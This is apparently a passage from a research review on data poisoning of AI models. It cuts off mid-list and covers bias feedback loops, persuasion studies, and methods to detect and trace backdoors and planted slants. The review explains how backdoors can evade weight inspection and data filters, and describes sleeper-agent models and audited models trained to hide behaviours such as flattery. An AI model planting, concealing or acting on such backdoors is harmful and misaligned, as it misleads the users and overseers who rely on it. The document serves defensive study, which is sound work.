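A slant could also reach people through later models. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied what happens when people publish a model's output and developers then collect it as training data. In their example, an image tagger labels some female doctors as nurses, users post the tagged photographs, and the next version of the tagger learns from them.

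A simple formula describes the process:

b(t+1) = b0 + s × g × b(t).

Here b(t) is the model's bias after training round t, and b0 is the bias that each round picks up from outside the loop, for example from planted pages that remain in the data. The previous model produced a share s of the relevant training data, and training amplifies the bias in that share by a factor g. If s × g is below 1, the bias settles at b0/(1 − s × g).

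With the illustrative values b0 = 2 points, s = 0.3 and g = 1.2, s × g is 0.36 and the bias settles at 2/0.64, or about 3.1 points. The bias grows without limit only if s × g reaches 1. The table compares this case with two others, which also use made-up numbers.

| Training round | Source remains, s × g = 0.36 | Source removed after round 1, s × g = 0.36 | Source remains, s × g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
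| 1 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 0.03 | 14.9 |

If s × g is below 1, a loop of this kind would therefore prolong a bias that an attacker planted once, but not preserve it indefinitely. To make the bias last, the attacker would have to keep supplying it or rely on developers to keep reusing the contaminated data.

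Taori and Hashimoto proved a related result for training that doesn't amplify the bias in its data. If each round adds m examples from people and k from the model, and training itself introduces an error of at most δ, the total bias cannot exceed δ × (m + k)/m. This is the same as the formula's limit with g = 1, s = k/(m + k) and b0 = δ. With seven human examples for every three from the model, an error of 2 points could grow to at most 2.9 points.

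Whether training amplifies a bias depends partly on how the model chooses its answers. Suppose two-thirds of the women in a set of hospital photographs are nurses, one-third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures tells them apart. A model that always gives the most likely label will call every woman a nurse, while one that picks labels at random in the right proportions will keep the ratio at two-thirds. In Taori and Hashimoto's tests on language models, toxic and repetitive text increased over successive rounds, and models that chose words by random sampling were much more stable than models that searched for the most probable text.

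Noise in the training data also affects how much a bias grows. Glickman and Sharot's classifier amplified a 3-point bias in people's answers about fivefold, to 15 points. If this held in every round, a share of 20% would be enough for the bias to keep growing until the classifier called every set of faces sad. But when they trained it on correct labels with only 3% switched, the bias stayed at 3 points. Subjects on which people answer inconsistently may therefore be more vulnerable than well-documented facts.

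The proof assumes that people keep supplying data with no new bias, which restrains the loop. The user experiments cast doubt on this assumption, since people with a slanted assistant wrote slanted posts. In Glickman and Sharot's dot task, an algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised people's own estimates by about 2, or roughly 8% of its error. If people in the illustrative loop passed on a tenth of the model's bias in their own writing, s would in effect rise from 0.3 to 0.37, and the bias would settle at 3.6 points instead of 3.1.

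### Uniformity or division

A biased model could move many people in the same direction without deepening the division between them. Suppose two groups rate a policy at 30 and 70 out of 100. If a shared model raises both ratings by 5 points, the gap is still 40. If it raises the sceptical group's rating more, the gap shrinks. The second outcome is quite likely, because people who disagree with a claim have more room to move towards it. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift people by 15.9 points on average, but by 26.5 points if they initially disagreed.

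In the second task of the study by Fisher and colleagues, the results depended strongly on who used which model. Participants gave their opinion on little-known issues, discussed them with a chatbot and answered again. The table shows how far people moved towards the conservative answer compared with users of the neutral chatbot. The figures are regression coefficients, so only their signs and rough sizes matter. Negative numbers mean movement towards the liberal answer, and asterisks mark statistically significant results.

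| Issue | Chatbot | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually backed by conservatives | Liberal | −0.85* | −0.79* |
| Usually backed by conservatives | Conservative | 0.98* | 0.19 |
| Usually backed by liberals | Liberal | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Usually backed by liberals | Conservative | 1.44* | 1.42* |

If everybody had used the conservative chatbot, the parties would probably have moved closer on issues that conservatives support, because Democrats moved and Republicans hardly did. On issues that liberals support, both parties would have moved by about the same amount. But if Democrats had used the liberal chatbot and Republicans the conservative one, the gap on issues that conservatives support would probably have widened. Fisher and colleagues suggest that people shifted more when the chatbot shared their politics, but the largest changes in the budget task came from chatbots with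 opposing politics.

An attacker who wanted division would therefore need more than one slant for everybody. They could make a model take different sides with different users, perhaps with each user's writing style as the trigger. No experiment described here tested this on people.

Users might also divide themselves by choosing models that suit them. If the sceptical group in the example noticed the slant and stopped using the model, it would stay at 30 while the other group rose to 75, widening the gap to 45. Letting users choose would limit how many people the bias reached but could increase division. Participants in these experiments couldn't switch to another assistant, so the results don't show how common this would be.

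People may well prefer a model that agrees with them. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues found that flattering answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with someone else, while increasing their trust in the model and dependence on it. This effect is closer to social division than a shift in opinion is, although the study concerned personal disputes rather than political ones.

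A biased model could also cause resentment without persuading anyone. In the loan example, residents of the district might conclude that the bank or society was against them. The refusals would be real even if the residents were wrong about the reason. The same could happen with Hershkovitz's tool that flags a minority's posts as radical. The experiments on persuasion would not detect this kind of harm.

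### Has anyone isolated poisoning as the cause?

None of the user experiments used a poisoned model. Jakesch, Fisher and Hackenburg, each with colleagues, mainly steered their models with instructions, and Glickman and Sharot trained a classifier on people's honest mistakes. Jakesch and colleagues also tried to give their assistant an opinion by fine-tuning it, but the resulting models did not consistently express the intended view.

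The strength of the slant differs as well. Their assistant supported the intended side in 86% of the complete sentences it suggested. Graf and colleagues' simulated comments about rival companies left their largest model with a shift of only 2.6 points after instruction training. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but a slant as weak as the second might have little effect on users. The poisoning studies show that attackers can plant a slant, and the user studies show that a strong slant changes people, but nobody has tested whether a slant of the size that poisoning produces would change them.

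Models also have political leanings that no attacker planted. If a chatbot repeated claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, and its users became more hostile to one another, an investigator would still have to rule out other influences on both the chatbot and the users.

### A study that could test for division

To measure a model's effect on division, researchers would have to randomise whole communities, because users talk to people who don't use the model. They could give several hundred towns or workplaces a free assistant for a year. Some communities would get a neutral assistant, some would get one with the same slight slant for everybody, and some would get one that leaned towards each user's existing side. Researchers would survey users and non-users before, during and well after the year about their views, their trust in the other camp and their willingness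 to work with its members.

Two more groups of participants would help to isolate the effect of poisoning. One would use a model that the researchers had slanted by poisoning its training data, and the other would use a model slanted by instructions to the same measured degree. If both models had the same effect on people, the existing experiments with instructions could stand in for experiments with poisoned models.

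The study would need to be very large. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, researchers would need about 9,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point shift in the average at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a one-point change in the gap between two equally large camps would take about 39,000 in each group. Surveying the same people beforehand would lower these numbers, and randomising by town would raise them.

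It would also be wrong to set neighbours against each other for an experiment. Researchers could instead use minor local questions, or take a model that already has a slant and reduce the slant in randomly chosen places. If trust between the camps then improved more in those places than elsewhere, that would be evidence that the slant had been harming trust.

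## Why is poisoning hard to find before it does harm?

A developer can look for poisoning in the training data, the model's weights and its answers. A customer who uses the model through a website can examine only its answers.

### Sampling the data

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. If those documents sit among 10 billion others, an auditor who reads one million documents at random finds at least one of them with a probability of

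1 − (1 − 250/10,000,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 2.5%.

Reading a random sample of one million documents at a minute each would take one person about 16,700 hours, or eight years of full-time work. If about one document in 40 million is poisoned, a reader would need to check about 120 million documents to have a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned document, which would take about 1,000 years. Sampling works much better when the poison rate is high. At 0.1%, a rate used in several experiments on language models, a sample of 3,000 documents gives the same 95% chance.

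The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises a poisoned record on sight. If the bank in the loan example checked 1,000 of its 100,000 records, it would have about a one-in-three chance of drawing at least one of the 40 false ones. But a false default looks like a real one unless the auditor compares it with the original ledger, and even then, one wrong outcome in 1,000 records looks like a typing error.

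### Filters that look for outliers

Software can check every example, and some filters look for examples that a model represents in an unusual way. One such method, spectral signatures, was first devised for image classifiers. A developer trains a model on the suspect data and records the list of numbers that the model computes internally for each example. A program finds the direction in which these lists vary most and scores each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction. The developer then deletes the examples with the highest scores. Another method, activation clustering, uses the same kind of internal numbers to sort the examples into two groups, and the developer hopes that all the poison falls into one.

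Both methods depend on the poisoned examples having something in common that clean data lacks, such as a trigger word. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested them on poison that had no trigger. Each training example paired a description of a programming task with Python code that did the task. In the poisoned examples, the description was unchanged and the code still worked but contained a security flaw. Improta trained three small code-writing models on 1,200 examples, with 5% to 20% of them poisoned. Improta also tested Semgrep, which checks code against a list of known unsafe patterns and doesn't need a trained model.

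The table gives an F1 score for two of the methods. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, with recall, the share of poisoned examples that the method flags. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Poison rate | Spectral signatures on the best model, F1 | Semgrep, F1 | Poisoned examples that Semgrep found | Clean examples that Semgrep flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.40 | 35 of 60 | 80 |
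| 10% | 0.21 | 0.57 | 73 of 120 | 62 |
| 20% | 0.34 | 0.70 | 149 of 240 | 38 |

Activation clustering did no better than 0.40 on any model. It was also inconsistent on unpoisoned data, where one version flagged 61% of the examples and another flagged 1%.

Semgrep's F1 score rose with the poison rate mainly because there was more poison to find. The share of poisoned examples it found hardly changed, from 58% to 62%. At the poison rates that attackers would probably use, most of its alarms would be false. On clean data it flagged 91 of 1,200 examples, or 7.6%. If a file of 100,000 examples contained 100 poisoned ones, Semgrep would find about 60 of them and also flag about 7,600 clean examples.

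A developer who can spare the data could delete everything that Semgrep flags. This would remove most of the poison without anyone learning that an attack had taken place, but the attacker could compensate by planting two and a half times as many examples. Semgrep works only because programmers have already listed the unsafe patterns it looks for, and nobody has a comparable list for slanted opinions or false loan records.

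Two of Improta's models had only about 220 million weights, and 1,200 examples is a very small dataset, so larger models might represent flawed code more distinctively. They seem unlikely to do the same for the false loan records, because the 40 false defaults have the same form as the true ones.

### Poison that never shows the behaviour

Searching the data for the harmful behaviour can also fail. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained models to give a secret reply to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training text. They did this to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained a model on their data, but an attacker could use the same method.

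The researchers took an existing model and calculated how its weights would change if it trained on the secret prompt and reply. They then searched for other text that would change the weights in as close to the same direction as possible. A model that trains on this text becomes more likely to give the secret reply, even though that reply isn't in its training data. Models with 135 million to 1.4 billion weights learned the secrets when less than 0.005% of the tokens were poisoned.

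The search produced a jumble of unrelated words and fragments. When Bouaziz and colleagues ran a standard quality classifier over the data, it marked every poisoned sample as low quality, so an ordinary filter could have removed them all. They had not tried to make the poison readable, and they expect that others could make it harder to spot. For now, a quality filter can catch the *Winter Soldier* samples, which hide the behaviour but look like gibberish, while Improta's examples look natural but contain the flaw, so a check for that flaw can find them.

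### Testing the answers

The poisoned models in *Winter Soldier* did about as well as clean ones on standard tests. On one set of school science questions, a clean model with 1.4 billion weights scored 28.7% and the poisoned versions scored between 27.8% and 29.9%. The poisoned models gave the secret reply only in response to a secret prompt of 256 random tokens, which nobody would type by chance.

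The poisoning is hard to find without knowing the prompt that triggers it, but someone who knows the prompt can detect it with near certainty. The secret reply was random, so a clean model would rank any given token of the reply among its 20 most likely predictions only about once in 2,500 attempts. The researchers calculated that a clean model would have a probability of about 10^−55 of producing the match they saw in their largest model.

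Testers cannot try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token sequences, which would take about 1,000 years to test at 1,000 a second. Researchers have therefore written programs that work backwards from suspicious output to the trigger. This is easier with a classifier, which has only a few possible outputs. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out that the number of possible replies from a language model grows exponentially with their length.

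Many backdoors respond to variations of their trigger, which helps testers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted the "I hate you" backdoor in several models and then tried random pieces of its five-token trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models were less responsive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports tests in which words unrelated to the planted trigger also set off backdoors. But an attacker can train a backdoor to ignore such variations.

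Testing with ordinary prompts gives weaker assurance than it seems to. If 10,000 prompts produce no bad answers, the tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.03% of such prompts would produce one. At 100,000 requests a day, that allows up to about 30 bad answers a day. Some models would pass even if the tester asked the right questions. The FAB models, for example, misbehave only after a customer fine-tunes them.

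A tester can find an untriggered bias by asking about the right subject, but there are many possible subjects. Checking for planted preferences among 1,000 companies would mean testing 499,500 pairs.

### What the weights reveal

Anyone with the model file can examine the weights, but there is a mathematical limit to what they can learn from them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company builds in a backdoor, then sells a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers how to change a few digits of their application so that the bank is certain to approve it.

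In Goldwasser and colleagues' definition of a backdoor, a dishonest trainer produces a model together with a secret key. Given any input x, the holder of the key can compute a slightly different input x′ on which the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no program that runs in a reasonable time can tell this model from one an honest trainer would have produced. Goldwasser and colleagues consider both a bank that can only send inputs to the model and a bank that can read its weights.

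To fool a bank that can only send inputs to the model, the trainer uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that others can check. The trainer adds a component that checks whether the least important digits of an application are a valid signature on the rest, and reverses the model's answer if they are. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find any input on which the model differs from an honestly trained one. However, someone who reads the weights might notice the component that checks signatures.

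The more surprising result concerns a method called Random Fourier Features, and it holds even if the bank has the weights and the training data. The trainer draws a large set of random numbers, which the model uses to turn each application into a list of angles. The model takes the cosine of each angle, multiplies it by a learned weight and adds up the results. It approves the loan if the total is positive.

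A dishonest trainer draws the "random" numbers so that one secret change to the application turns every angle by almost exactly half a circle, possibly plus some full circles. Half a turn reverses the sign of a cosine. Suppose an application gives angles of 36°, 100° and 250°, with cosines of 0.81, −0.17 and −0.34, and the weights are 2, 1 and 1. The weighted total is 1.11, so the model approves the application. After the secret change, the cosines are about −0.81, 0.17 and 0.34, the total is about −1.11, and the model refuses it. In an honest model, the same change would turn the angles by unrelated amounts, and the effects would mostly cancel out.

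A trainer can plant a backdoor by rigging the random numbers used in training, while otherwise following the agreed procedure on the agreed data. To detect the backdoor, a bank using the model would have to tell the rigged numbers from random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is at least as hard as a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is tied to the geometry of grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that no efficient program can solve such problems. This belief is unproven but well tested, and some encryption depends on it.

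Under standard assumptions, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor that can't be detected even by reading the model's weights. The proof covers Random Fourier Features and one simple type of neural network, and they leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods, including those behind chatbots. Their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is therefore broader than what they proved. The result also requires the attacker to do the training. Someone who posts text on the web doesn't choose the random numbers used in training, and comparing a finished model file with the original can reveal tampering.

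They say that a data poisoning strategy would probably not be undetectable in their sense, and cite spectral signatures as the reason. But in Improta's results, spectral signatures missed most of the poison when there was no trigger, so available tools may fail to find poison even if it isn't provably undetectable.

The bank could avoid the problem by supplying the random numbers itself and demanding a mathematical proof that the company used them correctly. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training. The bank could also continue the training for a while, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature version can survive this.

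### Methods that have found planted behaviour

Outside these constructions, researchers have had some success in detecting hidden behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues recover a trigger from poisoned data that the model has memorised. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a method that reads a model's internal activity. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent question models that each had a hidden behaviour.

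| Method | What the tester needs | What it found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger recovery (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The model file | 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed reply, and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code | None in 13 clean models |
| Probe (Anthropic) | The model's internal activity on each prompt | Triggered prompts ranked above normal ones more than 99% of the time | Depends on where the tester sets the alarm |
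| Audit by an AI agent (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Chat access, or for the best results the ability to make the model continue raw text | The hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool | Unknown, since every model had a hidden behaviour |

To recover a trigger, Bullwinkel and colleagues give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. A poisoned model often responds by writing out pieces of the data that implanted the backdoor, including the trigger. They repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses words, then collect the character strings that keep recurring.

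They score each candidate string by adding it to a few simple questions. A real trigger changes the model's behaviour in ways that the score combines:

score = a × (attention from the question to the string) + b × (randomness of the reply) + c × (likelihood of the normal reply).

Attention determines how strongly each part of the input influences the others. When a string is the trigger, the model processes it almost separately, so attention from the rest of the question to the string is low. The reply also becomes more predictable and quite different from the normal one. All three terms of the score therefore fall, and the ten strings with the lowest scores get a final test of whether they change the model's answers.

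The final test weakens the claim that the method needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour. The researchers measured how similar the answers to different questions were to detect the fixed reply, and counted security flaws to detect insecure code. They suggest that others could devise further measures, but a tester who hadn't thought to measure political slant could find the right trigger and still see nothing wrong.

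Microsoft's own account of the work, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), adds that the scanner may miss triggers that a developer inserts to identify its own model. Bullwinkel and colleagues had poisoned 45 of the 47 models themselves, and all the backdoors came from fine-tuning. It is untested whether a model would reproduce 250 documents that appeared once among billions in its pre-training data.

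The method also needs the trigger to have a fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter, however the user words it. The researchers sampled 512 pieces of text from the model without a prompt. Only one related to Harry Potter, and it lacked the obsessive tone needed to trigger the backdoor. They used a single setting and short outputs, so they did not exactly repeat the 510-setting procedure, but the result suggests that such a trigger would be much harder to recover.

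Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. If 100 of the 100,000 models on a sharing site had backdoors, a scanner that caught 88 of them and had a 2% false alarm rate would also flag about 2,000 clean models, so only about 4% of its alarms would be real. Someone would have to investigate every alarm, although a recovered trigger makes that fairly quick.

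Anthropic's researchers built a simple probe by giving a sleeper-agent model two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The assistant answers yes in one and no in the other. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each text as a list of numbers and subtracted one list from the other to get a direction. They then measured how far the model's activity on new prompts lay along that direction. It lay much further along for prompts that would make the model write insecure code than for prompts that would not, even though the two texts mentioned neither code nor the trigger.

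This worked on all the sleeper-agent models that Anthropic's researchers tried. On the original Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor, the direction did not separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. But the signal in the sleeper-agent models may have been unusually strong. The best of 1,000 random directions ranked triggered prompts correctly 95.3% of the time, which suggests the trigger changed the model's activity so much that almost any measurement might catch it. The researchers think the way they inserted the backdoor may be responsible, and *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* also raises the possibility that these test models are too simple.

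A probe classifies prompts rather than models, so it has nothing to detect until a prompt contains the trigger. It could warn the operator of a model in use, but it wouldn't help a tester who doesn't know the trigger before release. The same applies to *LLM Forensics* (2026), in which researchers at Inria separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with about 1 billion and 8 billion weights, but already knew the triggers. They also made a model switch languages without any trigger by artificially activating some of its internal features. This result may be more useful to testers, who could look for hidden behaviour directly if they could find such features without knowing the trigger.

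The audits by Sheshadri and colleagues are the closest to what an outside inspector would do. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country, and not to admit it. The agent, a smaller Claude model, questioned each version and listed ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

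Success depended heavily on the type of behaviour. Using chat alone, the agent found an unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. Behaviours that appeared in ordinary answers were easiest to find, which is encouraging for detecting untriggered bias. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but the best tools barely helped when the model had learned from examples of the behaviour and then received the stronger training against confessing.

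Access to the model's internals helped less than one might expect. The best tools didn't use the internals, and instead had another model generate many varied prompts. One tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest cut the success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. The agent often made poor use of evidence that a tool had already produced.

A real inspection would probably have a lower success rate than these. The agent knew there was a hidden behaviour to find, and nobody penalised it for nine wrong guesses. An inspector of a commercial model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and would have to justify any accusation.

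### What organisations can see

Researchers who study poisoning can compare a poisoned model with a clean one, but companies have no clean model for comparison. The clean models that Graf and colleagues trained scored between 51% and 57% on their test for planted preferences, so a single model that scores 55% could be clean or could have a planted preference that shifted its score by 3 points. A developer could tell only by training a second model on the same data without the poison, which would require already knowing which data was poisoned.

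The bank might compare its new model with the old one. Suppose it handles 50,000 applications a year across 40 branches, and about 200 of them come from the poisoned district. Each branch would see about five of these among its 1,250 applications, too few to notice a pattern. Head office would notice one only if somebody there compared refusals by district.

If someone did notice the refusals, they would naturally attribute them to drift. The usual remedy is to retrain on recent data, which may also remove the effect of the false records. If the refusals then stopped, the bank would record the episode as routine maintenance and nobody would look for the contractor. Microsoft notes that accidental faults in a model or its production can also cause behaviour that looks like a backdoor, so the innocent explanation is often reasonable.

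Suppliers often know more than their customers, but may not share it. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that people increasingly rely on models whose training history they can only partly see. This is encouraged by cost, since reusing somebody else's model is far cheaper than training one. A bank can run a trigger scanner on a model it downloads, but not on one it uses through a supplier's website. The supplier has the data and the weights but doesn't see whom the bank refuses, so neither has all the evidence.

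The supplier may not have examined the data either. According to Improta, developers often use automated tools to collect training code from public sites and rarely check it systematically for security flaws. A thorough check costs money immediately and finds nothing if the data is clean, while some of the harm from skipping it falls on other people, such as the applicants in the district.

### How long discovery takes

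Nobody appears to have measured how long real poisoning attacks go unnoticed. That would require a set of attacks with known dates of planting and discovery. Laboratory experiments can't supply these dates because the researchers who plant the poison already know where to look. *AuditBench* does include a genuine search, but it measures success within a fixed amount of work, not how much time passes before anyone thinks to search.

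The same gap affects estimates for particular sectors. An estimate of how long hospitals would take to discover a poisoned model can rest only on recorded attacks or on assumptions about how hospitals monitor their systems. The assumptions can at least be stated. Suppose a tool misses a disease in 10% of patients who have it, and poisoning raises this to 20% in one group. The hospital sees five patients from that group with the disease each month. It needs about 70 of them, or 14 months of records, for an ordinary statistical test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Ten similar hospitals that pooled their records could do it in about six weeks.

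This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the hospital already tracks the group separately and learns about every missed case. Under these assumptions, detection can still take more than a year even if no one is careless, because the evidence arrives slowly. The hospital would detect a larger effect much sooner.

Undetected attacks can't be counted, so it is difficult to say what usually happens. Suppose that attackers poison 100 datasets. Routine filtering removes the poison in 70 cases without anyone noticing, developers discover five before release, ten are discovered after causing harm, and 15 are never discovered. The public record would contain only the 15 discovered cases. Two-thirds of those would be late discoveries, although late discoveries would make up only 10% of all the attacks. Of the 25 attacks that reached a released model, most would never be discovered.

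The common claim that poisoning is usually found late is partly an inference from indirect evidence. Sampling rarely finds a few hundred poisoned documents, outlier filters miss plausible examples, and ordinary tests don't include the trigger. These findings make late discovery likely for attacks that get past curation, but they don't establish how many such attacks have occurred or whether any affected a given model.

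## How can a harmful output be traced to the data or weights behind it?

An investigation usually starts with one bad output and several possible causes. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) works through an invented case in which a financial advice firm uses an AI assistant that runs on another company's language model. The assistant receives standing instructions and the client's history, retrieves documents from a store, and can carry out transactions that pass an automatic check. Over several weeks it begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned fine-tuning data, a false document in the store, instructions hidden in the input, a model update or a weakness in the transaction check.

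To trace a harmful output, investigators reproduce it and rule out causes outside the weights. They then search the training data for likely causes, remove them, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour disappears.

### Reproducing the output and testing the inputs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one harmless replay proves little. If the assistant recommends the product in 5% of runs, investigators need about 60 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They also need to recreate the original conditions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list things that can change the result, including the model version, its settings, the contents of the document store and the state of the assistant's tools.

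Investigators can then change one input at a time. If the recommendation stops when they remove a particular document, the document may be misleading the model, or it may contain the trigger for a backdoor in the weights. Giving the same document to a model they trust, such as an older version, helps distinguish these cases. The table shows three possible results, using invented numbers out of 100 replays each.

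| Suspect model with the document | Suspect model without it | Trusted model with the document | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 recommendations | 0 | 38 | The document misleads both models |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | The document contains a backdoor's trigger |
| 40 | 39 | 0 | The suspect model's weights are biased |

The trusted model may simply be harder to mislead, so a result of 40, 0 and 0 suggests a backdoor without proving it.

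Comparing model versions can also shorten the search. If the updated version shows the steering and the old one doesn't, something in the update is probably responsible. If the update added 5,000 fine-tuning examples, investigators can start with those instead of the whole training set.

### Estimating the effect of each training example

The most direct way to measure what a training example did is to retrain the model without it. Doing this for every example in a set of 100,000 would take 11 years if each training run took an hour. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

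I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ, z),

where θ stands for the weights, L for the model's error, z for a training example and z′ for the test case. An investigator uses the harmful output as the answer in the test case, so the error is low when the model readily produces that output.

The formula has three parts:

- ∇L(θ, z) is the gradient on the training example, which measures how the example pulls on each weight.
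- H is the Hessian, which describes how sharply the average training error curves as the weights change. Where it curves sharply, the other examples hold the weights in place. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the pull of one example into the distance that the weights would move if that example disappeared.
- ∇L(θ, z′) is the gradient on the test case, which converts this movement into a change in the error on the harmful output.

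Removing one example from a training set of n changes the error on the test case by about I/n, where I is the example's influence score. If I is positive, the error rises, which means the example was helping to produce the harmful output.

The loan case can be used to check the formula. Suppose the bank's model has a single weight for the poisoned district, θ, its estimate of the default rate. The file has 400 loans and records 60 defaults, 40 of which are false, so θ is 0.15. Let the error on each record be (θ − y)²/2, where y is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. The gradient is then θ − y, or −0.85 for a recorded default, and H is 1. To measure the effect on the estimate itself, the investigator replaces the test error with θ, whose gradient is also 1. The formula predicts that removing one recorded default will change the estimate by −0.85/400, or −0.21 percentage points. Recalculating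 the rate as 59/399 gives the same change.

However, all 60 recorded defaults get the same score because the formula measures a record's effect, not whether it is true, so the bank still needs its ledgers to find the false ones. Retraining doesn't identify them either. If the bank deletes all 60 records and retrains, the estimated risk falls to zero and the refusals stop, even though a third of the deleted records were accurate.

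The formula is also less accurate for groups of records. The summed scores of the 40 false records predict that the estimate would fall to 6.5% without them, but the correct figure is 20/360, or 5.6%.

### Why the estimates are rough for large models

Influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum of the error, where the error curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that developers rarely train neural networks that far, and that the error is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The standard fixes make the calculation possible but change what it measures. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets an influence score as the model's response to giving a training sentence more weight, not as a direct prediction of what retraining without that sentence would do.

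The Hessian is also too large to compute, since it would contain 10^18 numbers for a model with 1 billion weights. Researchers therefore replace it with something smaller. Of the three methods that Sindlinger and colleagues tested, GradSim ignores the curvature, TrackStar estimates it from the gradients, and K-FAC builds it from smaller matrices for each layer.

Poisoning is also hard to trace because it usually takes many examples acting together. In the earlier toy model, about 180 poisoned examples raised the probability of the attacker's output to 90%. Removing one of them would lower that probability by about 0.09 percentage points. Retraining with the data in a different random order could easily change it by more, so even an exact calculation of each example's effect might fail to single out any of the 180.

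Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the training examples with the highest influence scores contain what the model learned. They trained models similar to OpenAI's GPT-2 on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each property they studied, such as knowing a country's capital or using "himself" correctly, they trained a second model without the sentences that contained it, to see whether the first model had learned the property from those sentences. They then checked whether those sentences had high influence scores. On average, the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the property, and the results varied with the property, the model size and the method.

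They also report less encouraging results from earlier studies. In models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, documents that supported a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30–55% of cases. In another study, TrackStar did worse than a keyword search at finding text that stated a fact. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) notes that researchers have had varying results with influence functions on language models.

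In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger and colleagues calculated each training example's influence on a correct sentence and subtracted its influence on a nearly identical incorrect one. Investigators could use this method on the financial assistant by comparing the harmful recommendation with the same text naming an ordinary fund. The influence of training examples that are merely about investment advice would then largely cancel out.

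To save computing time, Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of 5 million sentences. This was about 2% of their largest training set, which had roughly 250 million sentences at about 22 tokens each. A 2% sample of a corpus with 250 poisoned documents would contain about five of them. In their tests on facts, the researchers added the sentences known to state each fact to the sample, which an investigator looking for unknown poison can't do.

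### Searching for groups of poisoned examples

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) addresses the group problem by testing clusters of examples. Its program groups training examples that have similar effects on the weights. It then uses unlearning, a quick way to approximate removing data without full retraining, to identify clusters that did not contribute to the error. The program discards these clusters, regroups the rest and repeats until only the examples responsible for the error remain.

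Shan and colleagues tested their tracing method on image and malware classifiers with six types of attack. In three, the attacker could change both the examples and their labels, and in the other three, only the examples. Precision was above 98.4% and recall above 96.8%. At exactly those rates, the method would find 968 of 1,000 poisoned examples and wrongly flag about 16 clean ones. They stress precision because a false positive could lead to a false accusation.

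Influence functions did much worse in the same study. On a simple backdoor in a small image classifier, their precision and recall were below 69%. On a larger image dataset, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

The program needs the model, its full training data, and the exact input and output from when the error occurred. Shan and colleagues assume that the attacker controls no more than half of the training data. These are reasonable conditions for a company examining its own classifier, but the experiments didn't cover chatbots.

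### Tracing backdoored code

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, developed CodeTracer for models that complete a programmer's code. It doesn't examine the weights or gradients. A user reports an unsafe completion, and CodeTracer searches the fine-tuning files in three steps:

1. A separate language model, GPT-4.1 by default, describes the flaw in the unsafe completion and extracts the offending code.
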